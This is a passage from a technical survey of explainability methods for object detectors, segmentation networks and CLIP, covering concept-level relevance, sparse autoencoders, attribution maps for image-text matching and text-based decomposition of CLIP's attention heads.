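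*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared attribution maps with maps of human attention. For object detectors, the existing attribution methods were generally less faithful to the model than the attention maps of people doing the same detection task, even though the human maps contain no information about the model. Detectors and people may rely on similar parts of objects, but the faithfulness tests may also favour smooth maps that cover the object well.

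The team then trained a method to combine a model's gradients and features into maps that resembled human attention. Users found the new maps more convincing for both detectors and classifiers, but the maps were more faithful for detectors and less faithful for classifiers. A map that looks sensible to people may therefore be a better guide to a detector than to a classifier, though it would still mislead when a detector relies on something people ignore, such as a planted dot.

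Studies of whether explanations help people work with classifiers have given mixed results. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, asked 320 lay users and 11 experts to judge a classifier's answers with various kinds of help. Attribution maps were no more effective than similar images from the training set. On the harder task of identifying dog breeds, people who saw the maps and worked with the classifier did worse than the classifier alone. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps helped about 1,150 participants understand a classifier. The benefit varied widely between tasks such as spotting a bias and understanding failures.

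Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also found that automatic scores for attribution maps correlated poorly with how well people performed with the maps. If the same is true of detectors, raising an insertion score from 0.90 to 0.92 may not help someone find out why a detector missed a pedestrian.

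## Concepts inside segmentation and detection networks, from 2022

An attribution map for a segmented bus usually covers the bus. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that such maps add little when they resemble the mask or box the network has already produced. A map that extends beyond the object is more informative but still ambiguous. In one photograph, part of the evidence for a horse came from a hurdle, and a heat map alone cannot show whether the network responded to the hurdle's bars, its colour or something else. Researchers therefore began to ask which properties these networks recognise, as well as where. They often call such a property, for example "vertical bar", a concept.

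### Relevance through a single channel

L-CRP, the method that Dreyer and colleagues proposed, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Tsunakawa and colleagues had earlier used a related technique on the detector SSD. LRP starts with the score to be explained and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, according to how much each one contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, then neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

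$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$. Suppose that a neuron has relevance 6 and that two neurons below it contributed 2 and 1. They then receive 4 and 2. A neuron that feeds into several others adds up what it receives from each of them.

L-CRP pauses this process at a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets that of all other channels to zero, then continues down to the pixels. This produces an attribution map for that channel alone. In the horse example, the map for a channel that responds to vertical bars covered the hurdle.

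For a detector, L-CRP starts from the class score of one box. For a segmentation network, it starts with a value of 1 at every pixel the network assigned to the class, or at only some of them, such as those on the wheels of a bus. Unlike ODAM, L-CRP does not explain a box's coordinates.

To find out what a channel responds to, the team looked at the images in which it had the most relevance. Activity is a poorer guide, because a channel can respond strongly to the rider in a photograph without helping the network detect the horse.

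### Ablating relevant channels and active channels

Dreyer and colleagues tested this claim on two segmentation networks, UNet and DeepLabV3+, and two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. For 100 predictions per model, they ranked the channels of a layer, ablated them one by one from the top, and recorded how far the output fell. The scores below average the results over several layers. A higher score means the output fell faster.

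| Ranking of channels | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (one variant of LRP) | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Highest activity | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Mean activity | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

In all four models, ablating the most relevant channels hurt the output more than ablating the most active ones. The evidence for using LRP instead of a plain gradient is weaker, since the gradient did better on both segmentation networks.

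The explanations are also long. With the most concise variant of LRP, 17.8% of the channels accounted for 80% of the relevance in YOLOv6. In a layer of 512 channels, someone would have to inspect about 91. Rankings by activity require even more channels, at 44% or more.

### How much a channel relies on context

Because L-CRP gives each channel its own map, one can measure how much of a channel's contribution comes from outside the object. The context score of channel $i$ is the share of its positive relevance that falls there, averaged over $n$ images:

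$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)\,\bar m_{(p,q)}(x_j)}{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)}$$

Here $a^+$ is the positive relevance at position $(p,q)$ of image $x_j$, and $\bar m$ is 1 outside the object and 0 inside it. A channel with 3 units of relevance on the object and 1 unit outside it has a score of 0.25. For detectors, "outside" means outside the bounding box, so background within the box counts as part of the object.

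Grid saliency, the earlier method for segmentation, also measures reliance on context, but it cannot assign that reliance to particular channels. Activity maps can, but they tend to overestimate the reliance. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. When several giraffes stand together, the channel is active on all of them, so its activity on the neighbours counts as context even if the detector did not use that activity to detect the giraffe being explained.

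To check the scores, the team replaced the background with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed, which should be a lot if the channel relies on context. The correlation between L-CRP's context scores and this sensitivity was 0.55 for UNet, 0.68 for DeepLabV3+, 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. Scores from activity maps correlated almost as well, at 0.50 to 0.71, but they typically differed from the measured sensitivity by 0.40, compared with 0.17 for L-CRP.

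This check is partly circular because the context score and the sensitivity both depend on LRP. They could agree even if LRP credited a channel that had no effect on the output.

### The dog and the frisbee

Changing the image or the channels and then watching the output avoids this circularity. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that channels responding to dogs were relevant to frisbee detections. When they painted the dog out of a photograph, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee. Ablating the dog channels while leaving the photographs intact lowered the raw frisbee score by about 6% when a dog was present and had no significant effect when there was none.

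The ablation covers a set of images, so it is better evidence of a general pattern than the single missed frisbee, but it suggests that the dog channels usually have a modest effect. The frisbee's score may have been close to the detection threshold, or the painted-in background may have disturbed the detector. Other channels may also carry information about the dog, in which case the ablation removed only part of it.

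The team found a similar link between people and surfboards. Ablating person channels lowered surfboard scores more than ablating surfboard channels lowered person scores. In some images, ablating three channels was enough to make the detector miss the surfboard. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard, so people are a useful clue for detecting surfboards, while surfboards are little help in detecting people in most photographs.

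### Whether one channel is one concept

L-CRP treats each channel as a separate concept, which is risky. One channel in YOLOv6, for example, responds to waves around boats, blankets on beds and bird feathers. It may detect a single concept, a rippled texture, that the network uses for several classes. Even then, its context score depends on the class, because waves lie outside a boat whereas feathers are part of a bird. Dreyer and colleagues therefore calculate the score separately for each class.

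*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects more generally that a network need not give each property its own unit, and that if every concept needed its own unit, a network could not represent more concepts than it has units.

Other methods look for directions across many channels. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) adapts one such method, TCAV, to detectors. TCAV uses example images to find the direction in a layer that corresponds to a concept, then uses gradients to measure how sensitive a class score is to that direction. In a detector, this sensitivity can differ from box to box, so the calculation starts from the class score or the objectness of one box. For a missed object, the user draws the box the detector should have found, and the method compares it with the raw boxes the detector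 produced before removing duplicates. TCAV can only test concepts for which someone has collected examples, while a sparse autoencoder can find candidate concepts without such examples.

### Comparing segmentation networks across groups of patients

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study why a medical segmentation network fails on a new group of patients. They trained separate copies of SegFormer, a transformer, on brain scans from four groups: adults with glioma (a type of brain tumour), children with glioma, glioma patients in sub-Saharan Africa, and healthy adults. They then trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of each copy. Each autoencoder keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, 32 per input on average, instead of using a sparsity penalty.

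An automatic procedure named the features by where they were most active, for example at the edge of the brain or inside swollen tissue (oedema). *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the images or patches that most activate a feature may not explain it if the feature is not tied to one place. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may be incomplete for features with diffuse activity.

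To compare two networks, the team paired each feature of one autoencoder with a feature of the other. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both produced it, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

| Pair of training groups | Shared features |
|---|---|
| Adult glioma and child glioma | 58.9% |
| Adult glioma and sub-Saharan glioma | 43.2% |
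| Adult glioma and healthy adults | 36.1% |
| Sub-Saharan glioma and healthy adults | 19.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the networks share a core of features and have others specific to each group. They attribute the low overlap with the sub-Saharan group to differences in scanners and image quality. However, they do not report the overlap between two networks trained on the same group. Autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data, so part of the difference between groups may be noise. The sub-Saharan group also had only 60 scans, compared with 1,251 for adults with glioma, which could have affected what the network learned.

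### Correcting masks by steering features

The team then steered features to see whether this would repair bad masks. They either multiplied a feature's activity by a factor or added a constant to it:

$$z_k \leftarrow \alpha z_k \qquad \text{or} \qquad z_k \leftarrow z_k + \alpha$$

They first amplified the most active features in the 60 worst cases from each glioma group. This raised the average Dice score from 25.3% to 43.0% for adults, from 58.8% to 62.0% for children and from 59.2% to 63.8% for the sub-Saharan group. Most of the helpful features responded to background, and amplifying them removed false tumour areas.

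The largest improvement came when they applied the network trained on adults to children. The network marked far too much tissue as oedema, and its Dice score for that class was only 39.4%. Suppressing the oedema features raised the score to 74.2%, and the average over all classes rose from 67.8% to 76.9%. Deleting small isolated areas from the finished mask, a common clean-up step, raised the oedema score to 60.0% but lowered the scores for the other two tumour classes.

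In the opposite direction, the network trained on children missed oedema in adults. Multiplying the oedema features raised the Dice score for oedema from 45.2% to 48.5% and the average from 70.6% to 71.4%. Adding a constant raised the oedema score slightly more, to 49.3%, but lowered the average to 69.2%. Steering seems better at removing false oedema than at restoring oedema the network missed.

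These experiments show that the features influence the mask, but the size of the improvements is harder to interpret. The team tried steering strengths from −100 to 100 and judged them against the correct masks, which a hospital would not have for a new patient. They suggest using signals such as the network's uncertainty to choose the strength, but did not test this. A useful comparison would be to lower the network's final score for oedema directly, without an autoencoder, and measure how much of the gain remains. If that worked equally well, the features would still help diagnose the error but would not be needed to correct it.

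### What Segment Anything represents

Segment Anything, or SAM, outlines whatever object a user indicates, for example with a click. It learned from masks without class labels, so it is unclear whether it represents what an object is or only where the object ends. *Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced the model, reports a small test that compares masks in the same image by SAM's features, averaged over each mask. In three examples, the masks with the most similar features showed some similarity in shape and meaning, but it was imperfect.

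Espinosa, Yang and colleagues later compared SAM's image encoder with DINOv2 and with CLIP, a model that matches images to texts. Their paper, *There is no SAMantics!* (2024), found that SAM's features separated object classes poorly. *Bridge the Points* (2024) shows that the features are nearly identical within one object but distinct between neighbouring objects. This makes them useful for drawing outlines, but they were much less useful than DINOv2's features for finding the same kind of object in a second photograph.

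The most informative result comes from *SANSA* (2025), which examines SAM 2, a successor that also follows objects through video. A single linear layer trained on its unchanged features learned to tell object classes apart. The paper then adapts the features to make classes more explicit. This raised the linear layer's score by only 3.4%, but it improved few-shot segmentation, which finds a class from a few examples, by 28.6%. The linear layer should have improved more if the adaptation had mainly added information about classes, so that information was probably already there, mixed with details of colour, texture and the individual object. SAM 2 may not use it to draw masks, though, since a linear layer can read out information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

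*An Analysis of Data Transformation Effects on Segment Anything 2* (2025) follows an object through the stages of SAM 2. The features of a new video frame do not single out any object. After the model combines them with its memory of earlier frames, the shapes of objects stand out, but if several objects overlap, they all stand out. The chosen object stands out alone only after the model takes the user's prompt into account. This is a plausible account of how SAM 2 selects its target, but it is based on pictures of internal activity, not on ablation or patching.

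### Networks designed to explain themselves

All the methods above examine a network after training. *SegCompass* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead makes a sparse autoencoder part of the network. It is designed for instructions that require some reasoning, such as a request to outline the mug that matches a plate and is closest to the sink.

A language model that accepts images first writes out its reasoning. The autoencoder converts the model's internal activity for the image, the instruction and this reasoning into 65,536 features, with only a few active at a time. Further layers combine the active features into up to six queries. Each query produces a heat map over image features from SAM's encoder, and a decoder turns the heat maps into masks.

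The design does not seem to reduce accuracy. On the test images of ReasonSeg, a benchmark for such instructions, a SegCompass model with 7 billion parameters had an average overlap of 64.0% with the correct masks. VisionReasoner, which uses the same language model but passes written coordinates to a separate segmentation network, had 63.6%.

Lu and colleagues call the path from reasoning to mask a "white box" and support this with several correlations. Image patches on objects activate more features than patches on the background, and the most active patches cover the requested object better than randomly chosen ones. Masks also tend to be better when the autoencoder reconstructs the language model's activity more accurately, and when the heat map matches the object. The last result is unsurprising, because the decoder builds the mask from the heat map.

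None of these results shows that a feature has the role its label suggests. Barez and colleagues caution that many autoencoder features may have no causal role. One could ablate a feature for "white ceramic bowl" and check whether the mask moves away from the bowl, but Lu and colleagues do not report such a test. Information about the target could also reach the mask without passing through any feature a user can inspect, because the language model produces special tokens whose internal activity bypasses the autoencoder and goes straight into the queries, alongside the sparse features.

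ProtoSeg, which Sacha and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns prototypes for each class that correspond to patches of training images, and labels a pixel by how closely its features resemble them. A user can therefore see that a pixel was labelled "car" because it resembles, say, a certain wheel. The similarities determine the label directly, so the network certainly used them. But an ordinary deep network still computes the features, so the explanation doesn't show whether a pixel matched because of the wheel's shape, its colour or the road beneath it.

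## Explaining why CLIP matches an image to a text, from 2021

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image and a text match instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, as most detectors and segmentation networks do. An explanation of that score has to account for both inputs, but most attribution methods assume only one.

### How a written label becomes a class

CLIP consists of two separate networks. The image encoder, which is a convolutional network or a vision transformer, turns the image into a list of numbers, or embedding. The text encoder, a transformer, turns the text into an embedding of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, $F_I$ and $F_T$:

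$$S(I,T) = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

OpenAI trained both encoders together on images and captions from the web. The method, called contrastive training, compares every image in a batch with every caption in that batch. It then raises the similarity of images and captions that belong together and lowers the similarity of all other combinations.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a label for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the label with the highest similarity to the image. A softmax turns the similarities, multiplied by a fixed scale, into probabilities, which stay the same if every similarity rises by the same amount. A region of the image that raises the similarity to "dog" therefore may not help CLIP choose "dog" if it raises the similarity to "cat" just as much. Most of the methods below still use the plain similarity as their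 target.

### What a map of the image leaves out

Suppose that both encoders are linear, and ignore the division by the lengths of the embeddings. If $x$ holds the features of the image and $t$ those of the text, the embeddings are $Wx$ and $Vt$, and the similarity is

$$(Wx)^\top (Vt) = \sum_{i,j} x_i\,(W^\top V)_{ij}\,t_j$$

Every term joins one part of the image to one part of the text. For a photograph of a dog and a frisbee, the terms might be:

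| | "dog" | "frisbee" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Frisbee region | −1 | 3 | 2 |

An attribution map of the image shows only each region's total, which is 2 for both. Another model might match each word to the wrong region, with −1 and 3 in the first row and 3 and −1 in the second. Its rows and columns also each add up to 2, so neither a map of the image nor a ranking of the words would reveal the mistake.

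A one-word text has only one column, so the map loses no information. Image maps therefore suit one-word labels better than captions. CLIP's actual encoders are not linear, so one has to estimate the terms instead of reading them off the weights.

### Units that respond to photographs, drawings and words

Some of the earliest work on CLIP's internals examined single units of the image encoder. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a unit that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and images of the word "spider". In Inception, an older classifier, a unit that detected people responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

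The team inspected 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each interpretable on its own. Some units represented a particular person. More than 90% of the images that activated one unit most strongly were related to Donald Trump, and the unit also responded, more weakly, to Mike Pence.

Not everything CLIP recognises has its own unit. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team found no unit for the city. Later researchers also looked for properties in larger components. For example, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) labelled attention heads in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*.

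CLIP's image encoder responds to written words, so text in a picture can override the object. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's article *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes an apple that CLIP misclassified as an iPod because of a handwritten note.

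The units' responses may help explain how such errors arise. One unit responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP label it a piggy bank. This doesn't prove the unit caused the error, since the dollar signs would have changed the activity of other units too. Ablating the unit and checking whether the label returned to "poodle" would be a better test.

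Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, traced connections between features in CLIP's image encoder and in DINO, another vision transformer. They report that images containing written words use a different internal route from icons that express a concept through objects, such as fire for anger.

### Following relevance through attention

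In a transformer, information from one patch can pass through several others before it reaches the output, so the attention weights of a single layer are a poor guide to which patches affected the output. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) proposed a method that combines the weights of all layers.

For each layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the target with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the layer's attention heads. The result is a matrix $\bar A$. A second matrix, $R$, records how much each token (a patch or a word) has drawn on every other token so far. It starts as the identity matrix, because each token initially contains only its own information, and each layer updates it:

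$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

CLIP computes the image embedding from an extra token called the class token. Suppose patch 1 draws 0.5 from patch 2 in the first layer, and the class token draws 0.4 from patch 1 in the second. Patch 1 then has a relevance of 0.4 to the class token, and patch 2 has a relevance of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, although the class token never attended to patch 2 directly.

Chefer and colleagues also gave rules for explaining models in which words attend to image regions, and tested them on LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures. LXMERT's accuracy fell little even after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, starting with the least relevant. They also turned maps for the detector DETR into object masks, which had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the best earlier method. Both precision figures use a lenient overlap threshold of 0.2 and leave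 out small objects.

They did not test the method on CLIP. In later comparisons, where it is called GAME, it worked less well on CLIP. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because CLIP's attention is very sparse, with a few patches receiving nearly all the weight.

### Maps that highlight the background

A simpler approach is to compare the text embedding with the output for each image patch instead of the whole-image embedding. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found that the resulting maps often give higher scores to the background than to the object named in the text.

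They measured this by subtracting the average score on the background from the average score on the object, on a scale from −100% to 100%. The difference was negative for all five versions of CLIP on all four datasets, ranging from −9.9% to −27.9%. Grad-CAM also gave negative values with a vision transformer, but slightly positive ones with a ResNet.

Li and colleagues conclude that CLIP tends to focus on the background, but the evidence for this is weak, at least for the vision transformers. As Zhao and colleagues point out, CLIP computes the image embedding from the class token alone, so the final outputs for the patches do not affect the score. A map made from these outputs can favour the background even if CLIP relies on the object.

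Li and colleagues' method, CLIP Surgery, corrects the maps without further training. In ordinary attention, a patch compares its "query" vector with the "key" vectors of other patches to decide how much of each one's "value" vector to take in. CLIP Surgery compares the value vectors with each other instead:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s\, V V^\top)\,V$$

The rows of $V$ are the value vectors and $s$ is a scale. Each patch now draws mostly on patches with similar content. On PASCAL Context, a collection of everyday scenes, making this change in only the last layer raised the difference between object and background from −16.7% to 29.1%. The full method applies the new attention to several layers along a separate path that skips the feed-forward network, the other main part of each layer.

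The maps also contained bright spots in irrelevant places, and similar spots appeared when the text was an empty string. CLIP Surgery therefore subtracts a weighted average over all the labels from each label's map. In effect, the map then shows what gives a label its lead over other labels, rather than what makes it similar to the image. That lead is closer to what determines the classification. Together, the changes raised the difference to 34.3%.

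However, CLIP did not use the new path to compute its score, so the corrected map shows where the network holds information related to the label, whether or not CLIP used it.

### Maps from gradients

Grad-ECLIP, the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from the score itself. Let $o$ be the output of the last attention layer for the class token, and $v_i$ the value vector of patch $i$. The map is

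$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

The gradient measures how much each channel $c$ affects the similarity, as in Grad-CAM. The factor $\lambda_i$ is the raw match between patch $i$ and the class token's query, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It replaces the softmax attention weight, which would leave most of the map empty. The same procedure applied to the text encoder ranks the words of a caption.

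Zhao and colleagues tested the maps on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, tracking CLIP's accuracy as they deleted or inserted up to half of the pixels. They tested localisation on 12,419 images with outlined objects. MaskCLIP, in the table below, compares the text with the value vectors of the last layer.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Overlap with the object's outline (higher is better) |
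|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.471 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.404 | 0.248 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.576 | 0.347 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.890 | 0.287 |

Grad-ECLIP clearly performed best on deletion and the pointing game, but it tied with CLIP Surgery on insertion. It takes about 0.02 seconds per image, compared with 6.2 seconds for RISE.

Like CLIP Surgery, Grad-ECLIP changes the network to explain it. Besides loosening the attention weights, it merges the last layer's attention heads into one. When Zhao and colleagues kept the heads separate, the maps also highlighted some of the surroundings. They suggest that separate heads help CLIP encode context. If so, the map made with merged heads may leave out context that the original model uses.

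In a user study, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. However, practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone did the task without maps first. The reported p-value of 0.032 also matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would not reach the usual 5% threshold.

### Scoring pairs of words and regions

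To recover which word matched which region, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended integrated gradients to two inputs. They compare the image $a$ and caption $b$ with uninformative references, a black image $r_a$ and a caption of padding tokens $r_b$. For a model whose score $f$ is the product of two embeddings,

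$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}$$

$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i \Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki} J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

$J^a_{ki}$ is the derivative of entry $k$ of the image embedding with respect to image feature $i$, averaged along a straight path from the black image to the real one. $J^b$ is the corresponding average for the text. If the encoders are linear and the references are zero, $J^a$ and $J^b$ are $W$ and $V$, and the formula gives the terms in the dog and frisbee table.

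The values add up to the similarity only if every combination with a reference scores about zero. The team also started from a late layer of each encoder to save computation. At that layer, a patch's features contain information from elsewhere in the image, so the values do not strictly reflect one location.

For OpenAI's CLIP, the area under the image deletion curve was 16.3, compared with 20.5 for deleting patches at random and 20.3 for the next-best pairwise method. The patch with the highest value for an object's name lay inside the object's box in 79.0% of cases on COCO, compared with 54.6% for the next-best method.

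Pairwise values can also be negative. In images with two different objects, the value between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the value between a name and the other object was negative in 65.6%. This suggests that CLIP often counts a mismatch as evidence against a caption. To check this, the team replaced one object name in each of 100 captions with a plausible but wrong one. Both the similarity and the value for the object's box fell in 95.2% of cases.

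Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimated pairs by masking instead of gradients. Their method, FIXLIP, hides random patches and words and records the similarity $\nu(M)$ when only the tokens in $M$ remain. It then finds the values that best fit

$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

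Here $e_i$ is the effect of one token and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having two together. A pair can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word. Each token stays visible with probability $p$. Game theorists call the fitted pair values weighted Banzhaf interactions. Setting $p$ to 0.7 keeps most of the image and caption visible, which makes the inputs more like those CLIP was trained on.

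The method needs many scores, but they take little compute because CLIP encodes images and texts separately. For example, 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions take 2,000 encoder runs and give a million combinations. The number of pairs is a bigger problem. Together, the 196 patches of an image and the 30 tokens of a text form 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs FIXLIP considers only the most promising tokens.

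In one test, Baniecki and colleagues joined four ImageNet pictures into one image and wrote a text naming one or more of the objects. The score is the share of attribution with the right sign, which is positive between a word and the picture of the object it names, and negative between that word and the other pictures.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
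| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Second-order attributions | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIXLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The fall in the first two rows follows from the arithmetic of the linear case, since a map of the image can't assign regions to words. The fall doesn't show that these maps misidentify which regions matter overall.

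The pairwise methods ranked differently when the team tested faithfulness. FIXLIP beat the second-order attributions on insertion and deletion, probably because those attributions leave out the effects of single tokens and of pairs within the image or within the text. FIXLIP also predicted the similarity of masked inputs much better, but it has an advantage there because it fits exactly those similarities.

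In one example related to the errors caused by written words, the caption mentioned a doll, and the strongest pairwise interaction was between "doll" and an image patch containing the written word "dollar". CLIP had matched the image to a correct caption, but partly for the wrong reason. A map of the image alone could have highlighted the same patch without showing which word it was linked to.

### Segmenting objects from words

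Training a segmentation network normally requires people to outline thousands of objects. A CLIP map needs only a word, so one can make a map for every label and give each pixel the label with the highest score. Li and colleagues did this with CLIP Surgery and compared the masks with those of other methods, using the average IoU in percent:

| Method | Further training | PASCAL Context | COCO Stuff | Cityscapes |
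|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupViT | yes | 22.4 | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| ReCo | yes | 22.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |
| MaskCLIP | no | 22.4 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| CLIP Surgery | no | 29.3 | 21.9 | 31.4 |

These were good results in 2023 for a method without segmentation training, although the masks are rough. The maps can also guide Segment Anything, a model that draws better outlines. Li and colleagues gave it the highest-scoring points as clicks on the object and the lowest-scoring points as clicks on the background.

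A map that outlines objects accurately is not necessarily faithful to the model, as Zhao and colleagues also caution. In their comparison, CLIP Surgery matched the objects' outlines better than Grad-ECLIP but did worse on deletion. GAME beat MaskCLIP on the pointing game but lost to it on deletion. When CLIP labels the meerkat an iPod, a faithful map should highlight the written words, even if another map outlines the animal well.

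Localisation scores are also ambiguous because they depend on both the model and the explanation method. Moeller and colleagues use them first to show that their method is better than others, then to show which objects CLIP locates badly. In a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the animal's box, but for "snowboard" only 7% fell inside the board's box. Fine-tuning the model on COCO captions improved the scores for most objects. The explanation method stayed the same, so the earlier low scores must have been partly due to the model.

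About half of the worst cases came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. Moeller and colleagues infer that CLIP has trouble telling such objects apart. But as with the faucet beside the sink, CLIP may use the surroundings as evidence, and if it does, a map that spreads over them is accurate. One could test this by hiding the baseball field and measuring how far the similarity to "baseball bat" falls.

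## Describing CLIP's internal features in words, from 2023

Attribution methods for CLIP show which regions and words match, but not which property of a region CLIP recognised. In other networks, researchers usually name an internal feature by inspecting the images that activate it. CLIP's training puts image and text vectors in the same space, so researchers can skip this inspection, compare part of an image vector with the vectors of thousands of phrases, and label it with the closest matches.

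### Splitting the image vector into parts

A vision transformer builds its output by addition. Each layer adds a vector to the class token, which becomes the image embedding. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write the embedding as a sum:

$$F_I = c_0 + \sum_l m_l + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h}$$

Here $c_0$ comes from the class token's starting value, $m_l$ comes from the feed-forward network of layer $l$, and $c_{i,l,h}$ is what attention head $h$ of layer $l$ adds from patch $i$. Every term is in the space shared by images and text. The dot product of the embedding with a text vector is therefore the sum of the terms' dot products with that vector, and each of these is that term's contribution to the match.

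Summing one patch's shares across all heads and layers gives one cell of an attribution map. Gandelsman and colleagues turned such maps into object masks for 4,276 ImageNet photographs, with an average IoU of 54.5%, against 47.5% for the best earlier method. However, like the pairwise values of Moeller and colleagues, these shares come from late layers and do not strictly reflect one location.

To find out which terms matter, the team replaced some of them with their average over many images and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In ViT-L, a large version of CLIP, replacing all the feed-forward terms lowered accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference. The earlier layers still matter because they supply information that the last four use, but the sum includes only what each layer adds directly.

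### A vocabulary for each attention head

The last four layers of ViT-L contain 64 attention heads. The team described each one with an algorithm called TextSpan, which chooses from 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT:

1. Record the vector that the head adds for each of many images.
2. Take the dot product of every sentence with every one of these vectors, and pick the sentence whose values vary most from image to image.
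3. Subtract the part that lies along the chosen sentence from the head's vectors and from the remaining sentences.
4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

The third step keeps near-synonyms off the list. Suppose a head's vectors for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.8, 0.6) and "striped" at (0, 1). Their values have variances of 9, 6.12 and 1, so TextSpan picks "red" first. After the subtraction, the variance of "crimson" drops to 0.36 and the variance of "striped" stays at 1, so TextSpan picks "striped" second.

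For some heads, the first few sentences had an obvious theme:

| Head | Theme | Examples from the top five sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | A semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | A charcoal gray color; sepia-toned photograph |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Places | Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea; picture taken in Cyprus |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | Image with four people; an image of the number 10 |

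People assign the themes by reading the lists, and the themes can be ambiguous. The "counting" head, for example, may respond to groups of objects, written numbers or both. Other heads had no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may not represent any coherent property, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that some heads only make sense in combination.

Accuracy was still 72.8% when the team kept only the part of each head's output that lies along its 60 sentences and replaced everything else with averages. Random directions gave lower accuracy. So the sentences together capture most of what CLIP needs for classification, but an individual label could still be wrong.

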